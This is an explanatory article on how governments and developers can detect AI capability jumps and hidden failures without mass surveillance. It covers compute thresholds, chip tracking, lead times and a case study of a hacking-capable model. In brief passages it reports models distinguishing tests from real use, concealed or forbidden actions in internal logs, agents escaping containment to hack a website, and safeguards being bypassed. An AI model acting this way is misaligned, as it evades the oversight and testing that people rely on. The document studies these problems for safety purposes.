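# Monitoring new AI capabilities for sudden jumps and hidden failures without mass surveillance

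## Why new AI capabilities are monitored, and what a panopticon is

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do, how people use them and how they go wrong. Developers monitor their own products, while governments and independent evaluators do so from outside. Here, a "monitor" is any body that collects and interprets this information.

Monitoring is mainly meant to detect capability jumps and hidden failure modes. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same period. A hidden failure mode is a way a system can go wrong that its ordinary tests do not reveal. Either can leave little time to react, so a worried government might want to watch every computer and everyone who uses one. Such a system is usually called a panopticon, after an eighteenth-century plan for a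 prison. Much of the difficulty in designing a monitor is getting early warning without building a panopticon.

### Basic terms

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose ones, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights are set during training rather than chosen by a programmer. A computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, compares the output with the actual data, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs). A frontier developer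 is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. So a model can become more capable without a large new training run for anyone to notice.

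Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known benchmark for programs that recognise images. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, and another is having experts spend a week trying to get a model to help with a crime. Scores need careful reading, partly because ability is uneven. A system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

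An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps instead of only replying to a question.

Finally, developers differ in how they let people use a model. Some keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so the company's computers handle every request. Others publish the weights. Anyone with adequate hardware can download an open-weight model, run it in private and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

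### What developers know and governments do not

Developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and rules arrive late. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, responded to this gap with a proposal that later work still builds on. They pointed to several surprises: private firms had spread facial recognition widely, "deepfake" techniques had made video easy to manipulate, and recommendation systems were radicalising some viewers. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts after an issue had arisen, which was too slow and too haphazard.

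Their remedy was a permanent public capacity for measurement and monitoring. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They compared this to inflation, which governments track continuously because nobody could run monetary policy on the basis of occasional expert meetings.

Some of the measuring would cover systems already on the market. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer-vision products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they performed inconsistently across gender and skin type. IBM then updated its system. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both were single audits, and because companies keep updating their products,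 Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results.

The rest would concern capabilities still in development. Governments could count publications to see where researchers' attention was moving, follow benchmark scores, and track the money, data, talent and computing power going into research. One suggestion, which comes close to a search for hidden failures, is to compare scores on ImageNet with scores on harder variants that researchers had built. One variant has photographs that computers tend to misread, and another has cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores on the original rise much faster than scores on the variants, image recognition is becoming more capable without becoming equally reliable, and a regulator has a reason to look closer before hospitals or police forces buy it.

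Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should examine commercially available systems and seek no more access than an ordinary customer could expect to get. They also wanted testers to use existing datasets rather than gather new ones that might infringe privacy. They allowed an exception for security, where some monitoring would draw on classified data or on confidential exchanges with industry. This approach raises very few concerns about secrecy or privacy, but it gives less warning. A customer cannot test a model before its release, so a monitor with a customer's access learns of a capability jump at about the same time as everyone else.

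It also relied on the field publishing most of its results, but developers began to disclose less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which applied the 2021 proposal to the United Kingdom, used this case to argue that a government cannot rely on what companies choose to disclose. Independent trackers also depend on disclosure. The research group Epoch had compiled data on more than 500 notable models, but it had to estimate what developers did not publish and could not see unreleased models.

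The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore asked for more than its predecessors had. It proposed tracking an AI system's inputs (data, chips, energy), basic facts about the model, the developer's tests and safety checks, the number of users, recorded accidents, and side effects on everyone else, such as pollution or lost privacy. Government could require companies to report some of this in a standard form, and could act as a trusted intermediary, receiving commercially sensitive facts in confidence. The report also proposed pilot projects that could start immediately: a national repository of harms and failures, regular statistics on the use of computing power, and a request that developers tell the government when they plan a large training run.

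That last item would move the warning from the day of a model's release to a date before the model exists. But the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that nobody knew how long a government would need to prepare or what it could then do. It also warned that computing power might become a poorer guide to capability as methods grow more efficient, which would make any legal threshold set in FLOP less reliable too.

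Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap would widen, laws would be hurried and uninformed, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes and fit them to its own interests. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. By early 2026, a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties, but most were still voluntary.

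### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument against waiting until a technology's effects are clear comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows well enough what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and they appear only once people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and made it part of economic and social life. Writers on responsible innovation often cite this dilemma, although Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that these writers engage with Collingridge's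 work less deeply than the number of citations suggests.

Bengio and colleagues call the present-day version the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Monitoring addresses the first half of the dilemma by trying to learn a technology's effects while it is still easy to steer. Whittlestone and Clark were optimistic about this, because the technologies then worrying governments had been researched publicly for well over a decade, and "scaling laws" (regular relations between the resources spent on training and the performance of the resulting model) allowed rough predictions about systems that nobody had yet built. This argument is persuasive for steady progress but less so for a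 capability jump, which by definition departs from the trend. Forecasts are therefore weakest where a warning would be most useful. Early knowledge alone does nothing about the second half of the dilemma, because someone must still have the power to act on that knowledge.

The dilemma also applies to the monitor. A surveillance system is easiest to limit while it is being designed, but at that stage nobody can say how later officials will use it. Once agencies depend on it, its uses are well known, but it is hard to dismantle. This is one reason to decide what a monitor may observe before building it.

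### Bentham's prison and Foucault's reading of it

The panopticon was originally a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon*, a series of letters he wrote from Russia in 1787. The cells are around the edge, separated by solid walls, and an inspector's lodge is in the middle. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open grating on the inner side, so daylight shows the prisoner clearly to anyone in the lodge. Blinds and internal partitions keep the prisoner from seeing whether the lodge is occupied. Bentham estimated that a building 100 feet in diameter with six storeys of cells would hold 288 people.

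Ideally, a panopticon's inspector would watch every inmate at every moment. Since that is impossible, each inmate should have reason to believe that someone is watching and no way to rule it out. One inspector can then control many people. But Bentham did not think this belief would last without real inspection. Inmates would try small offences, then larger ones, and soon learn to tell loose inspection from strict, so the inspector had to actually watch as much of the time as possible.

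Bentham saw the danger of abuse and thought the design would prevent it. The head keeper could watch the under-keepers as easily as the prisoners, a visiting magistrate could see the whole prison at a glance, and any member of the public could come in to look. The idea for the building came from his younger brother Samuel, as Jeremy always insisted. According to Steadman, in *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*, Jeremy lobbied for twenty years and spent a lot of his own money without getting his prison built in England, while Samuel built a "school of arts" on the same plan in Russia in 1807.

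The word owes much of its present meaning to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose 1975 book *Discipline and Punish* treats the building as a model for a whole way of governing. *Panopticism*, the book's chapter on Bentham, begins with a town under plague regulations at the end of the seventeenth century. Guards lock the inhabitants in, and every day an official calls each of them by name to the window and records who is sick or dead. This surveillance is total, but it is an emergency measure maintained by force. The panopticon needs much less force. Its power is "visible and unverifiable" because the inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking. He therefore begins to police himself all the time, even when no one is watching. Foucault argued that schools, hospitals, workshops and above all the police spread this method from the prison throughout society.

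Foucault also gave a reason to doubt Bentham's safeguard. In his account, it does not matter who sits in the tower or why. A servant or a bored visitor would do, because the building's layout produces the effect. If he is right, inspecting the inspectors may stop them from abusing what they see, but it does not restore the freedom of people who behave differently because they might be seen.

### Companies, users and whole populations

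People object to a panopticon because it watches people, and monitoring AI need not start with that. Monitoring can cover a few companies and their data centres, the users of AI services, or the whole population. These groups differ greatly in size. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, while Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026.

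Suppose a government fears that a new model could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. If it watches the developer, it asks how the model scored on hacking evaluations, how much compute was used to train it and what safeguards it has. The developer gives up some trade secrets, and its engineers may have to answer questions about their work. If the government watches users, it searches the service's stored conversations for people planning such an attack. A nurse who pasted in a patient's notes loses some privacy, as does the patient, and a computer security student may have to explain homework that looks criminal. If the government watches the whole population, it scans every household's files and internet traffic in case someone is running a downloaded model at home, so even people who have never used AI lose their privacy.

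These kinds of monitoring have the same purpose but provide different information. The developer's test results can show that a model has become dangerous before anyone outside has used it, but not who will misuse it. Conversations can reveal misuse, as well as failures that no tester thought to look for. Scanning households mainly adds information about activity that no company can monitor.

Foucault's worry applies most strongly to users and the population. People who know that an official may read their questions to a chatbot, but can't tell when, have a reason not to ask about an illness or a political party. Companies normally operate without knowing when an inspector will visit, and for them Bentham's point about loose and strict inspection is sensible advice on auditing. His point may even apply to the models, since some can tell a test from real use and an evaluator would prefer that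 they couldn't.

The boundaries are less clear in practice, because a data centre rents its machines to customers, and a monitor that asks for detailed records of their use may learn about the customers too. Open weights are a harder problem. Bengio (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability found at a frontier developer could be running within a year on private machines, where no company logs the requests. The pressure to watch everyone is strongest at that point, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that preventive mass surveillance could be justified if a technology made mass destruction easy enough. Before then, the monitor has some months when only a handful of known companies have the capability.

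## Deciding what the system must detect

Those months are useful only if someone acts during them, so the designer of a monitor should start with the decisions it will inform and then work out what data they require. For each proposed measurement, the designer should name a body that could act, the action it could take, and the result that would make it act differently. If no result would change what anyone does, the monitor should not collect the data.

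The usual way to value a signal is to multiply the chance that it changes a decision by the benefit of that change, then subtract the drawbacks of collecting it, including false alarms. A model's score on a hacking evaluation is worth having because, if it is high, the developer can hold the model back and software companies can fix security flaws faster. Weekly counts of chatbot users in every town would be useless as a warning, because no official would do anything new if one town's number doubled, and collecting them would still reduce users' privacy a little.

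Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that officials have historically made little use of forecasts. One reason is that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change the odds. The review also matches kinds of policy to kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one is selling it. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects appear in the labour market, but governments must build the systems to deliver it earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, so under the decision-first rule it needs no alarm.

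### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. It has to cover confirming the warning, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. Suppose testers find a dangerous capability 20 weeks before attackers get it. If confirmation takes 3 weeks, agreement takes 5 and repairs take 16, the repairs will be finished 4 weeks too late. Either an earlier warning or a plan that everyone had agreed on in advance would close that gap.

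Researchers have measured few lead times. The best figures cover only hacking, where defenders with access to closed models can prepare until open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

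The time for useful action can also run out long before any harm occurs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a government that might one day want to restrain AI development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run the finished model. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, so a developer could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted them all. A government that wants no such model to exist therefore needs a warning before training finishes.

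### Six targets

The table applies the rule to six targets, with cyber and biological capabilities on separate rows. Only the cyber lead time is based on repeated measurement, and the others are rough judgements.

| Target | Earliest observable sign | Who holds it | Likely lead time | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in general capability | Partly trained versions score well above the earlier trend | The developer's training and testing staff | Weeks to a few months before release | Whether to delay internal use or release |
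| New dangerous capability: cyber | A model completes attacks that earlier models could not | The developer, then government testers with access | About 4 to 7 months until open-weight models catch up, by AISI's measure | Whether to restrict access and start urgent repairs |
| New dangerous capability: biological | Experts or novices get substantial help in supervised trials | The developer, then government testers with access | Not measured | Whether to add safeguards, withhold weights or tighten screening of orders for genetic material |
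| Acceleration through AI research automation | AI agents do a growing share of research, and gains come faster | The developer, in its internal records | Unknown, possibly very short | Whether to slow or restrain development |
| Failure or loss of control | Forbidden or concealed actions in logs of internal use | The developer | Weeks while the model stays inside the company, perhaps none afterwards | Whether to cut the model's access or postpone release |
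| Theft of a model | Foreign interest in the weights, or odd behaviour by an insider | Intelligence agencies and the company's security staff | Days to months before the theft, none after it | Whether to lock down the data centre |
| Misuse at scale | Similar suspicious requests from many accounts | The developer of a closed model; for open weights, often only the victims | Short, since harm may have begun | Whether to close accounts and warn likely targets |

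Most of the early signs are inside a few companies. None of the rows requires searching ordinary households, and only the misuse row depends on customer information. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for misuse and has reported people using AI models for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons.

The biological row is harder to act on than the cyber one, because evaluators can run an attack against a test computer but can't check a weapon design by building the weapon. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, the company found it hard to say with confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon. It concluded that the model might save even experts substantial time, and applied strong safeguards without settling the question. An uncertain result can still justify a precaution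 when the burden is small compared with the possible harm.

Acceleration means a lasting rise in the rate of capability gain. The suspected cause is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may not speed up progress, because the field may need it just to keep up its present pace. A monitor therefore has to watch both the automation and its results.

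### Dangers that nobody listed

The main objection to starting from decisions is that a list of targets contains only what its makers thought of. Mythos Preview supports this objection. It could find and exploit serious software flaws, although Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic then kept the model off general sale, which was the most important restriction it imposed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and commits the company to responses, did not require this restriction, and by Anthropic's own account the decision did not stem from the policy.

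Sarma and colleagues are also wary of alarm thresholds, meaning values fixed in advance at which a stated action follows. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy greatly. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, and experts dispute their significance when a system crosses them. Yet the same review recommends concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The two positions are consistent if a trigger starts a reassessment instead of a fixed response. The past milestones are also weaker evidence against thresholds than they seem, because no government had said in advance what it would do when a model passed a law exam.

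The objection shows that a monitor needs a small open-ended search alongside its list. Someone reads logs of what new models do inside the company, asks staff what surprised them, and gives testers some time without a set task. This search still informs a decision, if only whether to investigate further and perhaps build a proper test. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, and the model passed. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The review had looked for dangerous behaviour, but long tasks on a network were hard to reproduce in a test.

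An open-ended search needs limits, because the idea that anything might matter can also be used to justify collecting everything. A developer can restrict the search to how models behave inside its own systems, give it a small budget, and drop anomalies that lead nowhere. Searching strangers' conversations would reveal more anomalies but intrude much more on privacy.

### What governments still miss

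In 2024, the US government had gaps in how it reported and understood warnings about AI, as well as in how it detected danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined scenarios involving runaway AI research, stolen weights and a biological weapon designed with an open-weight model. Company employees would often see the first signs. A 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that a researcher noticed during development outside a formal test. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why skill at AI research was a security matter. In the runaway research scenario, the model went from research assistant to far beyond the best human scientists in a few days to a few months, which would leave little time to explain the danger.

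Wasil and colleagues proposed regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers, as well as inspectors based inside the companies and emergency drills. In the theft scenario, they put most weight on prevention, because a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, when knowing about it is much less useful.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. But government testing is now much stronger, at least for hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, which is soon enough to warn defenders but too late to influence the release of an open-weight model.

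In 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. They argue that if such gains come in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow, and monitors, like financial traders, will need to combine many imperfect signals as they arrive. Developers hold the most informative records, such as how many experiments AI agents run. A company that shares these records before its rivals do risks its competitive position and may attract regulation, so the review suggests agreeing on standard formats now, even if the data stay private for the time being.

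Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that governments need warning before anyone builds a system that could directly cause a catastrophe or one that can automate AI research. Once AI research can be automated, restraint would require monitoring how models are used as well as how they are trained. At a minimum, Barnett wants mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, with protection for employees who speak up. He believes nobody can currently identify the points of no return, so governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

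If Barnett is right, monitoring can show a government that the situation is getting worse, but not when to act. His argument is stronger for research automation, where nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous, than for hacking, where testers can measure how quickly a capability spreads. It also depends on early action having small downsides. Barnett thinks the downsides of his proposals are relatively small, while Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI.

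### From first sign to public harm: a model that finds software flaws

Mythos Preview's history shows how lead time gets used up. The first sign came early in 2026, when results during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general, though nothing in them was specific to hacking. Those results prompted the 24-hour review, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

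The hacking ability became clear in the tests that followed. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working programs that use a flaw to attack, only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. It also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Engineers without security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. As late as March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true, but outside readers could not know that the company was already using a much stronger model internally.

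The jump was easy to miss on older tests. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, so, as the research group Epoch AI explains, they could hardly separate it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while newer, harder ones showed a big gap. AISI independently found a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, though the technology news site The Decoder noted that this could be a single jump or the start of a new trend.

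The Decoder also reported a reason for scepticism. The security firm AISLE had shown eight models the code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and all eight, including a small open-weight model, spotted it. But spotting a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than searching a whole program for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

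When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it acted on the warning by giving access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. It also committed $100 million in usage credits to the effort. Repairs lagged behind discovery. Human experts checked the most serious reports before passing them on, and at the time of the announcement software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

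Meanwhile, the capability spread. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In June, GLM-5.2 reached the level of Opus 4.6, and CAISI then found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was even better at writing exploits. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts using simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In a test on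 known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Crosley's *Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic had six to seven months from its first internal use of the model until a comparable one was open to anyone. The public had about five months from the announcement, including two weeks due to Z.ai's delay. Software maintainers could have had about a month more if they had heard about the hacking results as Anthropic's testers produced them, which would have required no information about any user.

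To harm the public, someone now only has to run such a model privately and use it to attack an unpatched system. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived, but users aren't protected from a flaw until a maintainer writes a patch and they install it. If a system is still unpatched, the attack itself may be the first sign that outsiders see.

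## Watching chips, data centres and training runs

Testing a model cannot give a warning before training finishes, so an earlier warning has to come from monitoring the equipment. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and as much electricity as a town uses. The chips are mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many multiplications at once. Few organisations can assemble all this. Computing power is also the least personal thing to monitor, because counting chips reveals nothing about what people type into chatbots.

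Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. Barnett expects tracking new chips from the factory to be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

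### From chip sale to training run

Chip sales are the earliest signal. Chipmakers know who ordered what, and customs records show where the chips went. If a region imports far more GPUs than its known data centres could use, someone may be building another. These records can give long advance warning because the buyer still has to install the chips. However, they don't show what the chips are for, and smuggled chips may leave no record.

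The data centre is harder to hide because it needs a grid connection and usually planning permission, and satellites can photograph it under construction. Epoch AI already publishes capacity estimates for large AI data centres, based on satellite images and permits.

Once the chips are running, their power draw gives a rough measure of how much work they do. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 during training. Including servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site draws 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. In 70 days it performs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A monitor could estimate that total from an electricity meter, but could not tell from the meter whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Wasil, Reed and colleagues caution in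 *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that measurements this coarse may catch only large violations.

Only insiders can see the training run itself. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, knows which customer has been using thousands of chips for weeks. The developer knows the planned size of the run before it starts, and a law can require it to notify the government. This notice is the easiest signal to obtain and the most informative, but it depends on the developer's honesty. Sales records and power readings are useful partly because they make it risky for the developer to file a false notice.

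### Ten verification methods

Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways to check whether countries are obeying an international agreement to limit AI training. They assumed that a country is hiding a data centre or a training run, which is a harder case than a domestic regulator would usually face. The first five methods in the table don't need the suspected country's consent, the three kinds of inspection do, and the last two need rules that bind chipmakers.

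| Method | What it can detect | How a violator could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Undeclared data centres and chip factories, from their buildings, cooling units and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and projects that insiders know about | Keep the organisation small and secretive |
| Energy monitoring | Large data centres and perhaps large training runs | Mask the consumption, or put the data centre inside a power plant |
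| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips and equipment | Make chips locally or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared chips and excess capacity, plus forbidden training if the chips keep activity logs | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The number and type of chips made | Hide production lines |
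| Developer inspections | Unauthorised code and missing safeguards | Conceal code, or work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have moved somewhere undeclared | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, such as linking too many chips together | Modify the chip's built-in software, or spread training over many sites |

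A violator who evades one method is often still exposed to another. An underground data centre still needs chips that someone must buy, and staff who might talk. Wasil and colleagues rely on this overlap, but they give no estimate of how often any method, or all ten together, would succeed.

The precedents for this kind of monitoring come mainly from arms control and financial regulation, and some apply better than others. The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way. But the same chip can run both permitted and forbidden programs, so counting chips reveals little about how they are used.

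The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is discouraging. In 2021, Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed it on more models. A government hiding a weapons programme would have far more resources than those miners had.

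The methods also differ in whose information they expose. Satellite images and customs records mostly concern companies and states. Financial intelligence comes from banks, which also hold ordinary people's data, and inspections of developers include interviews with individual engineers. If banks reported only purchases above a high threshold, ordinary customers would be left out of the reports.

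### Estimating training compute, and the legal thresholds

Laws on frontier AI usually apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The standard estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in their 2020 paper on scaling laws.

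The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is 6 per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

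The 10,000 chips described above would take 70 days to do this.

Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, so N should count only the parameters each token uses. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Outsiders rarely know N or D for a closed model, so they often estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run.

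The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover the example model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

It would fall well short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 53, a 2025 California law. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure legislators raised from $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. They also removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation, which makes it harder for the state to keep up as the technology changes.

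New York's legislature also used 10²⁶ when it first passed its frontier law in 2025. The 2023 federal executive order, since revoked, had set the same figure for reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) described the federal government as still grappling with how to govern frontier models.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

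Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, at which the same tenfold fall would take anywhere from 25 months to less than 7.

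Dividing by six every year is also too simple, because many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Gains at a frontier developer may therefore overstate what a group with few chips could achieve. The group would also have to learn techniques that the leading companies keep secret.

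Even so, some frontier models already fall below California's compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to capability.

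Anthropic reported these figures itself. They make its engineers look good, but they also weaken any argument for leaving its models outside the law. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a later stage of training does not account for the missing compute. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Mythos, having exceeded 10²⁶. If they did, the threshold would still have covered the model whose hacking ability caused the most concern.

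California's AI safety law did not cover a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish attributes the gap to relying on the compute threshold alone, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

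Efficiency also makes physical detection harder. Under the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 chips could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months while drawing 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for an industrial building. A developer could also split a run among several small sites that exchange data over the internet, which is called distributed training.

Barnett lists several ways governments could respond to distributed training. They could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. The last option would turn a check on data centres into surveillance of network traffic. Watching chips protects privacy only as long as dangerous models need a lot of them. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train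 a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Lower thresholds, company thresholds and first filters

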